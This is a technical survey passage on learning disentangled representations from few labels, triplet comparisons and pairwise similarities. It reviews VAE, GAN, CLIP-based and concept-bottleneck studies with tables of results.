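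Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2021), in *Challenging the Semi-Supervised VAE Framework for Text Classification*, asked which parts of the framework a classifier needs, since users discard the decoder after training. They tried removing z and removing the KL term. Without the KL term, the model's implicit prior is the average of the encoder's outputs, which makes generating new text impractical but does not affect classification. They trained each version on 4,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled texts and averaged the accuracy over five runs.

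| Accuracy (%) | AG News (topic) | DBPedia (topic) | IMDB (sentiment) | Yelp (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts only | 86.98 | 96.97 | 81.02 | 92.47 |
| Full semi-supervised VAE | 87.89 | 97.75 | 83.34 | 92.85 |
| Without z and KL term | 87.85 | 97.58 | 84.79 | 93.77 |

The smaller model was as accurate as the full one. In further tests with 1% to 100% of the labels, only four differences between the full model and its simplified versions were statistically significant, and three of them favoured a simplified version. Removing z shortened each training step by 14% to 26%, while removing the KL term saved no time. The separation of content from style depends on the free variable z, but z made no measurable contribution to accuracy. A low error rate on labels, including on MNIST, is therefore weak evidence that a model has disentangled anything.

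Other methods have overtaken these models as classifiers. By 2020, Teng and colleagues listed virtual adversarial training, mean teacher and entropy minimisation as the state of the art in semi-supervised learning, and none of these uses a generative model. They still saw a use for the models on sequences with occasional labels, such as fruit fly tracks with notes on behaviour, where a user may want to generate new sequences as well as classify existing ones. Summing over all classes, as U does, is infeasible for such data because the number of possible label sequences grows exponentially with length. Their method instead samples the missing labels and uses the true label at any time step that has one. On MNIST, treated as a sequence of length one, it reached higher accuracy than the 2014 objective with less training.

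## Training and choosing models with 100 to 1,000 labelled images

The semi-supervised autoencoders left all the unlabelled factors mixed in one free variable. Giving each factor its own coordinate is a harder problem, and the study of 12,600 unsupervised models found no way to identify the good runs without labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models to test whether labels for 100 or 1,000 images are enough to solve this problem.

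### Four kinds of label, two ways to use them

Locatello and colleagues used dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB. One hundred images make up 0.01% of dSprites, 0.02% of Shapes3D, 0.4% of SmallNORB and 0.5% of Cars3D. The remaining images have no labels, but the models still train on them. A perfect label gives the exact value of every factor in an image. To imitate a person labelling in a hurry, they also degraded the labels in three ways:

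- Binned labels merge the values of each factor into at most five categories, so that the 40 orientations in dSprites become five.
- Noisy labels give each factor a 10% chance of having a random value.
- Partial labels cover only two factors, drawn at random.

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* compares two uses of 100 to 1,000 labelled images. Supervised model selection trains models without labels, scores each one on the labelled images and keeps the best. Semi-supervised training uses most of the labels in the training loss and holds back the rest for choosing a model.

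To study model selection, they trained 36 models for each method and each set of labelled images, one for each combination of six regularisation strengths and six random seeds. Across four methods (β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I), four datasets, two label counts, four kinds of label and five random draws of the labelled images, this came to 23,040 models. They trained another 28,800 models with semi-supervision.

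### Choosing a model with 100 labels

Choosing a model requires a score that works with few labelled images. Locatello and colleagues tried MIG, DCI disentanglement and the SAP score, which is calculated by training a classifier to predict each factor from each latent variable alone and measuring the gap between the two most predictive variables. They compared each score's ranking of the models with rankings from 10,000 test images. With 100 labels, MIG and DCI agreed well with nearly all the test scores. SAP agreed less, since a classifier cannot learn to recognise the 183 car models in Cars3D from 100 images. With 1,000 labels, SAP improved considerably and the other two slightly.

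Imprecise labels had little effect on model selection. Binning did not hurt selection and even helped SAP, whose classifiers then had only five classes to tell apart. Noise lowered the correlation slightly, and partial labels lowered it most, although it remained high. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

So few labels are probably enough because they are used only to choose among 36 existing models, which takes about five bits of information, and the models differ widely in quality. But the chosen model can be no better than the best of the 36.

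### Adding the labels to the loss

Semi-supervised training maximises

$$\mathrm{ELBO} + \beta R_u - \gamma_{\mathrm{sup}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[R_s], \qquad R_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[z_i\log\sigma(r_i(x)) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here R_u is the method's own unsupervised regulariser, such as FactorVAE's total correlation penalty (with its sign reversed, because the objective is maximised). The label z_i is the value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The encoder's mean for coordinate i is r_i(x), and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The code has ten coordinates, and R_s applies only to the first d, where d is the number of factors. R_s thus fixes in advance which coordinate should hold which factor.

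R_s is the binary cross-entropy, a loss normally used for yes-or-no labels. If a camera has five heights, rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the label is 0.75, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when σ(r) is 0.75. It rises to 0.69 when σ(r) is 0.5 and 1.11 when σ(r) is 0.25. Because the loss is larger for a two-step error than for a one-step error, the term trains the encoder to learn the order of the heights. A squared-error version gave significantly worse results.

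The study used 90% of the labelled images for this term and the other 10% to choose among 36 models (six values of γ_sup for each of six regularisation strengths, with one seed). With 100 labels, that left only ten images for choosing a model.

### Training against selection

Locatello and colleagues counted how often each approach did better on a randomly drawn disentanglement score and image set. With 100 labels, semi-supervised training did better in 70.5% of trials when the labels were perfect, 67.5% when they were noisy and 64.8% when they were binned. With 100 partial labels it had no advantage, at 50.0%, but this rose to 62.6% with 1,000 partial labels.

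The results depend on the score used to select models, which these pooled figures don't show. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which semi-supervised training beat unsupervised training of the same method, when MIG was used to select the unsupervised model. The standard error is three to five percentage points.

| Method | 100 perfect labels | 1,000 perfect | 100 partial | 1,000 partial | 100 with shuffled order |
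|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 53.9 | 74.2 | 34.1 | 47.2 | 33.9 |
| FactorVAE | 64.5 | 75.2 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 39.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 58.5 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 68.8 | 34.4 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 64.9 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 61.6 | 30.5 |

With 100 perfect labels, the β-VAE gained almost nothing from training on them. Semi-supervised training beat models selected by SAP 72% to 82% of the time, so SAP's poor selection probably explains part of the pooled 70.5% win rate. With 1,000 labels, semi-supervised training has a clear advantage whichever score is used to select models. With 100 partial labels, using them to select models by MIG did at least as well as training on them for all four methods.

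For the last column, Locatello and colleagues randomly renumbered the values of each factor before training, so that neighbouring camera heights no longer had neighbouring labels. They selected the competing models with ordinary labels. Semi-supervised training lost 60% to 70% of the comparisons. None of the test scores depends on the order of the values, so the false order in the loss must have caused the harm. Animal species and hairstyles have no natural order, unlike size, angle and position.

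They also trained an encoder on only the labelled images, without a decoder. It disentangled the factors less well than the methods that also used unlabelled images. This suggests that those methods learn much of the disentanglement from the unlabelled images, and that 100 labels mainly guide what they learn.

A final test measured how well simple classifiers could predict the factors from the learned codes. With 1,000 labels, the semi-supervised codes did better in 65% to 81% of comparisons. With 100 labels and selection by MIG or DCI, they did better in 44% to 64%, which is close to even.

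### What "0.01%" costs

A perfect label covers every factor, so 100 labelled images require 300 judgments on Cars3D, 400 on SmallNORB, 500 on dSprites and 600 on Shapes3D. Some of these judgments would be hard for a person, such as choosing among 32 horizontal positions. Locatello and colleagues estimate that the whole study would take about 8.57 years on one graphics processor, or almost an hour and a half per model. At that rate, training 36 models takes about two days, and trying all four methods takes more than a week.

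The percentage of images labelled means little. dSprites contains one image for each combination of its factor values, 737,280 in all, so 100 labels cover about 0.01% of it. Adding a sixth factor with ten values would multiply the number of images by ten and reduce that share to 0.001%. For a collection of photographs, the useful figures are the number of labelled images and the number of judgments per image.

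Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, derived such a number for an easier task. They assume that a model has already separated the factors, and that the user needs labels only to find out which coordinate corresponds to which named concept. Their estimator predicts each concept from all the coordinates at once, with a penalty (the group lasso) that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant coordinates to zero. It then pairs concepts with coordinates so that the surviving coefficients are as large as possible and no coordinate serves twice. To estimate the coefficients to within an error E, it is enough to have

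$$n \;\ge\; \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

labelled examples, where d is the number of concepts, δ the permitted probability of failure, σ² the noise in the labels, p the number of features computed from each coordinate, and c a constant that grows with the correlation between coordinates. The number of concepts enters only through a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 6 concepts to 60 raises the bracket from about 45 to 65. Each example must still have a label for every concept, so the number of judgments grows about fourteenfold.

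The guarantee requires nearly uncorrelated coordinates, with correlations below 1/14 (about 0.07), though the estimator also worked in experiments with stronger correlations. On rendered images of objects in varying positions and lighting, the estimator's linear version matched 49% of the concepts to the wrong coordinate with 10 labels, 34% with 20, 3% with 100 and none with 1,000. The coordinates came from CITRIS-VAE, which was designed for this kind of data. On a synthetic set where another model had recovered the factors poorly, 20% of the matches were still wrong with 100 labels. More labels eventually corrected the matching but did little to improve how well the coordinates predicted the concepts.

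Labels can also serve only to read factors out of a finished code. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on 100 labelled images from Shapes3D kept 89.0% of the accuracy they reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3% for an earlier method, DyGA. This ratio measures how quickly a classifier learns from the code, not how many labels are needed to obtain the code.

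### Larger images and a different kind of generator

The networks in the 52,000-model study were small VAEs for images of 64 × 64 pixels. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (Nie, Karras and colleagues, 2020) used larger images and a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. StyleGAN's generator first turns its random input into "styles" that control each of the generator's layers.

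Nie and colleagues gave the generator a second input, a factor code c with one number per factor, and added an encoder that shares most of its layers with the discriminator. Three terms then tie the code to the images:

- On generated images, the encoder must recover the code that went into the generator. This needs no labels, and it stops the generator from ignoring c.
- On the few labelled real images, the encoder must output the true factor values.
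- On blends of a labelled real image and a generated one, the encoder must output the two codes blended in the same proportions. This spreads the scarce labels over many new examples.

They tested the method on two rendered image collections of their own. Isaac3D shows a robot arm in a kitchen, with nine factors and 737,280 images, and Falcor3D shows a living room, with seven factors and 233,280 images. Results came close to those with full labels when only 0.25% of Isaac3D (about 1,840 images) or 2.5% of Falcor3D (about 5,830 images) was labelled. With one judgment per factor for each image, that is roughly 16,600 and 40,800 judgments, far more than the 100 labels of the VAE study.

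Nie and colleagues also scored the generator separately from the encoder. They trained an "oracle" encoder on all the labels, used it to predict the factors in generated images, and computed a MIG between the requested and predicted factors. The table shows both scores on Isaac3D with 0.1% of the labels, about 737 images.

| Model | MIG of the encoder | MIG of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on labelled images only | 0.73 | none |
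| The same encoder with blended images | 0.83 | none |
| Semi-supervised StyleGAN | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| More weight on code recovery in the encoder | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| No code recovery in the generator's loss | 0.72 | 0.13 |

In the bottom row, the encoder still recovers the factors fairly well but the generator no longer responds to them, which could also happen with the decoder in the digit models. The rows above it show a trade-off, although the encoder score of 0.88 varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.12). The GAN's benefit is control over new images, and on this measure it added nothing over blending for a user who wants only the encoder.

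On CelebA, Nie and colleagues used 0.5% of the labels, about 1,000 portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. They changed one attribute at a time and judged the resulting images by eye. The images look convincing, but they do not establish that each code changes only its own attribute.

### When nobody can list the factors

No list of attributes such as age, gender and hair colour fully describes a photograph of a face. In *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021) simulated this with synthetic images by labelling some factors and never labelling the rest. On Shapes3D, for example, they labelled the three colours but not size, shape or viewing angle.

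The table gives DCI scores for the few-label β-VAE of Locatello and colleagues and the method of Gabbay and colleagues. Where some factors have no labels, the score covers only the labelled ones.

| Image set | β-VAE, all factors labelled, 1,000 labels | β-VAE, some factors labelled, 1,000 labels | The same with 100 labels | Gabbay and colleagues, some factors labelled, 1,000 labels | The same with 100 labels |
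|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cars3D | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| dSprites | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| SmallNORB | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The β-VAE does badly once some factors have no labels, and with 100 labels it fails almost completely. Gabbay and colleagues ran it with shuffled label order, which handicaps it, so the drop may overstate the problem. But the shuffling does not seem to be the only cause. On Shapes3D with 1,000 labels, a linear classifier could read the floor colour from the β-VAE's remaining coordinates with 100% accuracy. The supervised term puts a factor into its assigned coordinate but does not stop the other coordinates from encoding it too.

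Gabbay and colleagues use one classifier per labelled attribute. On unlabelled images, a penalty on the entropy of the classifier's output pushes it towards a definite answer, which leaves little room in its probabilities for other information. Everything else goes into a residual code, a set of free parameters learned for each training image instead of produced by an encoder. These codes start as random numbers, so they initially contain nothing about the attributes, whereas even an untrained encoder's output would reveal them. Added noise and a penalty on large values then discourage the codes from storing what the classifiers already supply. A separate encoder later learns to produce residual codes for new images. The floor colour could be predicted from the residual code with only 11% accuracy, against 10% by guessing.

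Having few labels still limited the classifiers' accuracy outside Shapes3D. With 100 labels per attribute, they identified attribute values correctly 51% of the time on Cars3D, 41% on dSprites and 39% on SmallNORB.

### Labels from a pretrained model

Gabbay and colleagues then replaced the human labeller with CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and sentences into a common space, with images close to sentences that describe them. A user lists the possible values of an attribute, such as "blond hair" or "a person with glasses", and the 1,000 face photographs closest to each phrase receive that label. An image that matches two values of the same attribute, or none, stays unlabelled.

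This method reduces the human effort to writing 24 short phrases for seven attributes, but it uses more supervision. With 1,000 images for each of the 24 values, it has up to 24,000 labels for a collection of 70,000 faces. Its success therefore doesn't show whether 100 labels are enough for photographs.

Gabbay and colleagues evaluated edits of real faces by using 40 pretrained attribute classifiers to measure how much changing one attribute altered the others. When their method changed gender, the average disturbance to other attributes was 0.44, compared with 0.78 for StyleCLIP, an editing method that also relies on CLIP. But StyleCLIP changed gender more strongly (0.57 against 0.20). For glasses, StyleCLIP disturbed the other attributes less (0.35 against 0.49). Gabbay and colleagues warn that such measurements can mislead, and they rely mainly on example pictures to judge the edits. Their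 method handles only attributes chosen before training, and it struggles with highly variable regions such as hairstyles.

Later work has compared labels from pretrained models with human ones. Most of it concerns concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict named concepts (for a bird, its bill shape and breast colour) and then predict the class from those concepts alone. These models have no decoder, so the studies test whether the concepts are correct and separate, but not whether a model can generate images from them. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP often links expert-defined concepts to the wrong images even when it classifies the images well. A few human concept labels raised concept accuracy by 29.95%. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models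 the Answer?*, found that labels from pretrained models differ markedly from expert labels on some tasks, and that accurate concepts do not reliably score well on other measures of quality.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines the positions of images in a pretrained model's space with human labels for 340 images. It then estimates each concept for every other image using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby labelled examples and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The table compares DCI disentanglement for four kinds of supervision.

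| Images | Pretrained model's labels only, best of three methods | 340 human labels, trained from scratch | 340 human labels with CLIP | Human labels for every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CelebA faces | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Skin lesions | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Birds | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With 340 labelled images, the score was 0.81 on the synthetic Shapes3D dataset but 0.40 on CelebA faces, which is the most direct evidence here on how far synthetic results carry over. Labelling all 39 concepts on 340 CelebA portraits takes more than 13,000 judgments. Part of the gap in scores may come from attributes that occur together, such as beards and gender, a problem that also affects models with more labels. Skin images are harder still, with a score of only 0.28 even when every image was labelled. For birds, replacing CLIP with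 DINOv3 raised the score from 0.56 to 0.71, so the choice of pretrained model can matter more than a modest change in labelling effort.

### Scenes with several objects

A code with one coordinate for colour cannot represent both colours in a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) therefore combines a VAE with slot attention, which divides the image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, until each represents one object. The model splits each slot into blocks for position, presence, shape, colour, size and material. For labelled images, an algorithm matches slots to true objects, and the loss compares each block with the corresponding label of the matched object.

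The model was tested on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with up to ten simple objects each. Labelling 1% of its 70,000 images means labelling every object in 700 scenes. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the model predicted each property correctly.

| Images with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (700) | 88 | 84 | 71 | 22 |
| 5% (3,500) | 96 | 90 | 81 | 44 |
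| 15% (10,500) | 97 | 94 | 84 | 79 |
| 100% (70,000) | 99 | 97 | 93 | 91 |

Size and material are easier to guess than colour because they have two values each and colour has eight. But 22% for colour is not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Results therefore differ greatly between factors at the same percentage of labels.

The differences matter when a program uses the predictions. Tiwari and colleagues passed them to Popper, a system that searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. With labels on 1% of the images, Popper could learn the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed labels on more than 25% to learn a rule requiring a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It could not learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% of the images labelled, but it could with 75%, when the predictions of both colour and position had become reliable.

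Tiwari and colleagues also trained models to classify skin lesions as malignant or not on one collection of photographs, then tested them on another. With 1% of labels, the slot model was correct on 74.7% of the new collection, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. On the original collection, the slot model scored 65.7% and DINOv2 81.5%. The slot model's advantage on the new collection looks fragile, because with 15% of labels its accuracy there fell to 64.0%, below DINOv2's 67.3%. When they used the 1% model's predictions to learn the rule "is malignant", the best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.16.

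## Triplet and pairwise similarity judgments

A triplet is a judgment that example A is more like B than like C. Triplets suit continuous factors such as light direction. Most people could say which of two photographs of a face has lighting more like that in a third, but few could look at one photograph and say that the lamp stood 35 degrees to the left. The semi-supervised face model predicted light direction poorly from six exact labels per person.

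A single triplet gives little information about the code. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (Ridgeway, 2016) ranks types of supervision by how tightly they constrain the code. A label fixes the code of a photograph. If the code of A is already known, the statement "A and B show the same person" puts B at the same point, and a numerical distance puts B somewhere on a sphere around A. A triplet requires only that B be closer to A than C is. However, triplets avoid two problems with numerical similarity ratings: people use different scales, and their ratings drift during a session.

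### The probability of a triplet

Karaletsos, Belongie and Rätsch (2015), in *Bayesian Representation Learning with Oracle Constraints*, treat triplets as data that a VAE should explain, just as it explains pixels. Let D be the distance between two codes, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. (This is Ridgeway's convention; the original formulas have an extra minus sign that reverses the meaning.) The probability that someone judges image i to be more like j than like l is

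$$p(t_{ijl}) = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{e^{-D_{ij}} + e^{-D_{il}}}$$

If D is 0.5 between i and j and 2.0 between i and l, the probability is 0.607/(0.607 + 0.135) = 0.82. Only the difference between the distances matters, so distances of 3.0 and 4.5 give the same probability.

Because the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each latent variable, D has to compare distributions. Karaletsos and colleagues define it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has no convenient formula for normal distributions, so in practice they average the KL divergences in the two directions. For two distributions with variance σ² and means δ apart, this average is δ²/(2σ²). With a variance of 1, the distances 0.5 and 2.0 correspond to means one and two units apart. With the same means but half the standard deviations, which represents greater certainty, the distances would rise to 2 and 8 and the probability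 to 0.998.

The joint model generates images as an ordinary VAE does and draws each triplet answer from a distribution that depends on the codes of the three images involved. The training objective is the ELBO plus the expected log-probability of the triplets. In the example above, the observed answer adds log 0.82 = −0.20 to the objective, and the opposite answer would add −1.70. Training on the opposite answer would move the codes of i and l together and those of i and j apart. All images share one encoder, so the triplets also affect the codes of images that appear in none of them. The decoder must still reconstruct every photograph, which discourages the model from discarding information about lighting when all the triplets concern identity.

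### A mask for each question

How similar two items are depends on the attribute being compared. Suppose photographs A and B show the same person under different lamps, while A and C show different people under the same lamp. A is more like B in identity and more like C in lighting. If a model uses a single distance for both comparisons, its probabilities for these two answers add up to 1, so it cannot assign a high probability to both.

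Karaletsos and colleagues therefore give each question Q a mask, a list of weights between 0 and 1 with one weight for each latent variable h:

$$D^{Q}_{ij} = \sum_h m^{Q}_h\, D^{h}_{ij}$$

For example, suppose A and C differ by 3 in one latent variable, A and B differ by 3 in another, and there are no other differences. If the identity mask gives these variables weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance from A to B is 0.3 and the distance from A to C is 2.7, so the correct answer, that A is closer to B, has a probability of 0.92. A light mask with the weights reversed gives the same probability to the answer that A is closer to C. The model learns the masks during training, along with the encoder and decoder, so nobody has to specify which latent variables hold identity.

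A mask selects a block of latent variables but does not separate the variables within it. If several of these variables have equal weight and the encoder is equally certain about each, rotating them leaves every distance unchanged. Later work provided formal guarantees for a simpler judgment, namely which of two examples has more of one named factor.

### Yale Faces with simulated answers

The experiment used 2,414 photographs of 38 people from the Yale Faces set, with 300 held out for testing. The questions concerned identity, light azimuth (left to right) and light elevation. Karaletsos and colleagues simulated the answers from the dataset's records, drawing 100,000 random triplets per question. They compared their model with a plain VAE, which uses no triplets, and with metric learning, which trains a network without a decoder to learn codes from triplets alone. They then used simple predictors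 to recover each factor from the codes. The table shows the errors on test photographs after training on all three questions.

| | VAE | Metric learning | Joint model, no masks | Joint model, masks | Masks, 500,000 triplets per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (% wrong) | 18.2 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Light azimuth (degrees) | 20.4 | 27.1 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| Light elevation (degrees) | 10.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
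| New triplets (% wrong) | 34.0 | 27.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Triplets halved the identity error even without masks, but they barely improved the lighting predictions until masks separated the questions. Using five times as many triplets reduced the identity error further but made the azimuth predictions slightly worse.

The 5.7% error in the bottom row is hard to explain. If azimuth and elevation vary independently, a single distance can correctly answer at most about three quarters of random triplets on the two questions, so the error should be near 25%, which is roughly what metric learning had. The figures in that row are probably not comparable.

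The decoder's contribution is clearest when the triplets concern only one factor. Trained on azimuth triplets alone, metric learning had an azimuth error of 13.5 degrees and an identity error of 70.0%. The joint model had an azimuth error of 16.4 degrees and an identity error of 18.7%, about the same identity error as the VAE.

Karaletsos and colleagues checked the masks visually by combining the identity variables of one face with the azimuth variables of another. The resulting image had roughly the right face and lighting, but the eyebrows came from the wrong person and the skin shading mixed both images. They attribute the eyebrow error to shadows, which often cover that part of the face in this dataset.

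### The price in comparisons

Labelling identity, azimuth and elevation for all 2,114 training photographs would take 6,342 labels. The experiment used 300,000 triplets, about 47 times as many, and the largest run used 1.5 million. Fewer triplets helped much less. In a separate run with masks, the identity error was 19.0% with 100 triplets per question (no better than the VAE), 15.7% with 1,000 and 12.7% with 10,000. Even using 10,000 triplets per question requires almost five times as many judgments as labelling the whole training set.

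Some of this annotation effort is unavoidable. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019), a guide for experimental psychologists, recommends starting with d·n·log n triplets to place n items in d dimensions, since a number of this order is provably enough. Direct labelling takes d·n values, so triplets require log n times as many judgments. For the two lighting angles of 2,114 photographs, that is about 32,000 triplets against 4,228 labels. The rule does not account for the pixels, which might allow an encoder to learn from fewer triplets.

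If exact values exist, a computer can generate triplets from them without new human judgments, as Karaletsos and colleagues did. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) likewise derived its "human" odd-one-out answers for emotional videos from existing human ratings. Comparisons are therefore worth collecting only where people cannot supply reliable values, or where nobody knows which factors to ask about.

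### Shoes, with the decoder removed

Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos (2016), in *Conditional Similarity Networks*, kept the masks but dropped the decoder to work with larger images. Their network maps a photograph to 64 numbers and applies a different mask to them for each question. The loss for a triplet is max(0, D(i,j) − D(i,l) + h), where D is the masked distance, j is the image judged more similar to i than l is, and h is a fixed margin. Once D(i,l) exceeds D(i,j) by more than the margin, the triplet adds nothing to the loss, whereas the softmax loss keeps falling as the gap widens. A penalty on the size of the masks encourages the network to use few numbers for each question.

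The data were 50,000 photographs of shoes, with questions about type, intended gender, heel height and closure. Veit and colleagues again generated the triplets from existing annotations, without adding errors. They used 200,000 training triplets per question, or 800,000 in all, whereas labeling the 35,000 training photographs on all four questions would take 140,000 labels. The results on new triplets, where guessing gives an error of 50%, were as follows.

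| Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| One network, no masks | 23.72 |
| Four separate networks, one per question | 11.35 |
| One network, 16 numbers reserved for each question | 10.79 |
| One network, learned masks | 10.73 |

Almost all of the gain came from treating the similarity questions separately. Learning the masks improved on fixed blocks by only 0.06 points, and it helped only when triplets were plentiful, because the network had to learn the masks as well as the codes.

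Mixing the questions also damaged the rest of the network. Veit and colleagues froze each network's image features and trained a new classifier on them to recognise 30 shoe brands, which were not used in the triplets. Features from the original pretrained network gave 54.00% accuracy. Triplet training without masks lowered this to 49.08%, while training with masks kept it at 53.67%. The masks prevented most of the loss, but the triplets did not improve the features for this task. The evidence that the masks separate the attributes is mostly visual, and consists of maps of each masked subspace in which the shoes are arranged by the relevant attribute.

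### Pairs judged similar or dissimilar

A pair label drops the third image and says only whether two examples are alike in some respect, or how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Batmanghelich (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, built a VAE whose code has a block u for the factor of interest and a block v for everything else. The probability that a pair is similar depends only on u:

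$$g = \sigma\big(\eta_1(\eta_2 - \|u_i - u_j\|^2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, η₂ = 2 sets the threshold and η₁ = 1,000 sets its steepness. Two codes are almost certainly "similar" if their squared distance is below 2, and almost certainly not if it is above 2. Chen and Batmanghelich also apply the β-VAE's heavier KL penalty to u, but not to v, with β between about 2 and 10, so that u holds only what the pair labels require. With β = 1, u also encoded the thickness and slant of handwritten digits.

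They computed the labels from known factor values and supplied 0.01% of all possible pairs. The table lists the resulting numbers of pairs, counting each pair once. The one-factor MIG used here subtracts the information about the factor in the most informative variable of v from the information about it in u. The prediction score is Cohen's kappa for the two categorical factors and R² for the angles; both are 1 for perfect prediction.

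| Images and factor | Training images | Labelled pairs | MIG | Best MIG without labels | Prediction | Best prediction without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit | 60,000 | 180,000 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, class | 60,000 | 180,000 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Yale Faces, light azimuth | 1,903 | 181 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 3D chairs, rotation | 69,131 | 239,000 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
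| 3D cars, rotation | 14,016 | 9,800 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so the same 0.01% of pairs means three judgments per image on MNIST and one for every ten images on Yale Faces. Labelling every MNIST digit would take a third as many judgments. The Yale result is more impressive, since it used 181 similarities in place of 1,903 azimuth labels. But each similarity was a number calculated from the exact angle between two lamps, and people are unreliable at giving such numbers.

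Labels for dissimilar pairs seem to be essential. Dual Swap Disentangling, an earlier method that uses only the similar pairs, had a MIG of 0.01 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Chen and Batmanghelich suspect that it gave every image nearly the same u, which satisfies every "similar" label.

Their own method has a different weakness, sensitivity to label noise. When they flipped binary labels at random or added noise to numerical ones, the MIG fell as the noise increased, and at a noise level of 0.1 it was only better than or comparable to that of the unsupervised methods. The steep threshold is a likely cause. If two codes with a squared distance of 1 are wrongly labeled dissimilar, the log-probability is about −1,000, compared with −1.70 for the contradicted triplet in the earlier example. In runs with 2,000 triplets, Karaletsos and colleagues flipped two fifths of the answers. Their model's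 error on triplets rose from 18.4% to 46.2%, which is close to guessing, but its accuracy on identity fell only from 92.6% to 89.1%, presumably because it learned most of its information about identity from the pixels.

Doctors judge the severity of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from two or three breathing measurements, with no single agreed number, so Chen and Batmanghelich calculated how similar pairs of patients' measurements were. From these similarities and chest scans of more than 9,000 patients, their model learned a one-dimensional u that predicted the percentage of destroyed lung tissue with an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the best unsupervised method. Kappa for the standard six-category severity grade was also higher, at 0.24 against 0.09, but still low.

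### Odd-one-out choices by people

Every comparison in the experiments so far was computed from known values. Human answers are noisier, and the largest collection of them comes from psychology. The THINGS project shows people three everyday objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and asks which is the odd one out, without naming a property to compare. Choosing the car implies that the suit is more similar to the flamingo than to the car, and that the flamingo is more similar to the suit than to the car, so one answer gives two triplets.

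*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) learned a code for 1,854 objects from about 1.5 million such choices, without any images. Each object has a vector of non-negative numbers, and the similarity S of two objects is the inner product of their vectors. The probability of choosing a pair as the most similar is e^S for that pair, divided by the sum of e^S over the three pairs. Rotating all the vectors would leave every inner product unchanged, just as rotation left the VAE's fit unchanged. But a rotation usually makes some entries negative, which is not allowed, and replaces zeros with small values, which the prior makes less likely. The prior is a mixture of a narrow bell curve at zero and a wide one, which favors codes where most objects have values near zero on most dimensions. After training, VICE deletes any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value confidently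 above zero.

VICE predicted 63.8% of held-out choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree, the estimated ceiling was 67.3%. An earlier model called SPoSE, which has a simpler prior, did about as well with all the data (63.7%). With 5% of the data, about 75,000 choices, SPoSE was only slightly better than guessing, while VICE was still well above chance.

Nobody knows the true factors behind these choices, so researchers cannot calculate MIG or DCI. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead trained each model from 20 random starting points and checked whether the same dimensions reappeared. On average, 87% of VICE's dimensions had a close match in the other runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE. This agreement is evidence of statistical identifiability, but not of structural identifiability. VICE used 44 dimensions and SPoSE used 52. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such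 as those for categories, functions and colours.

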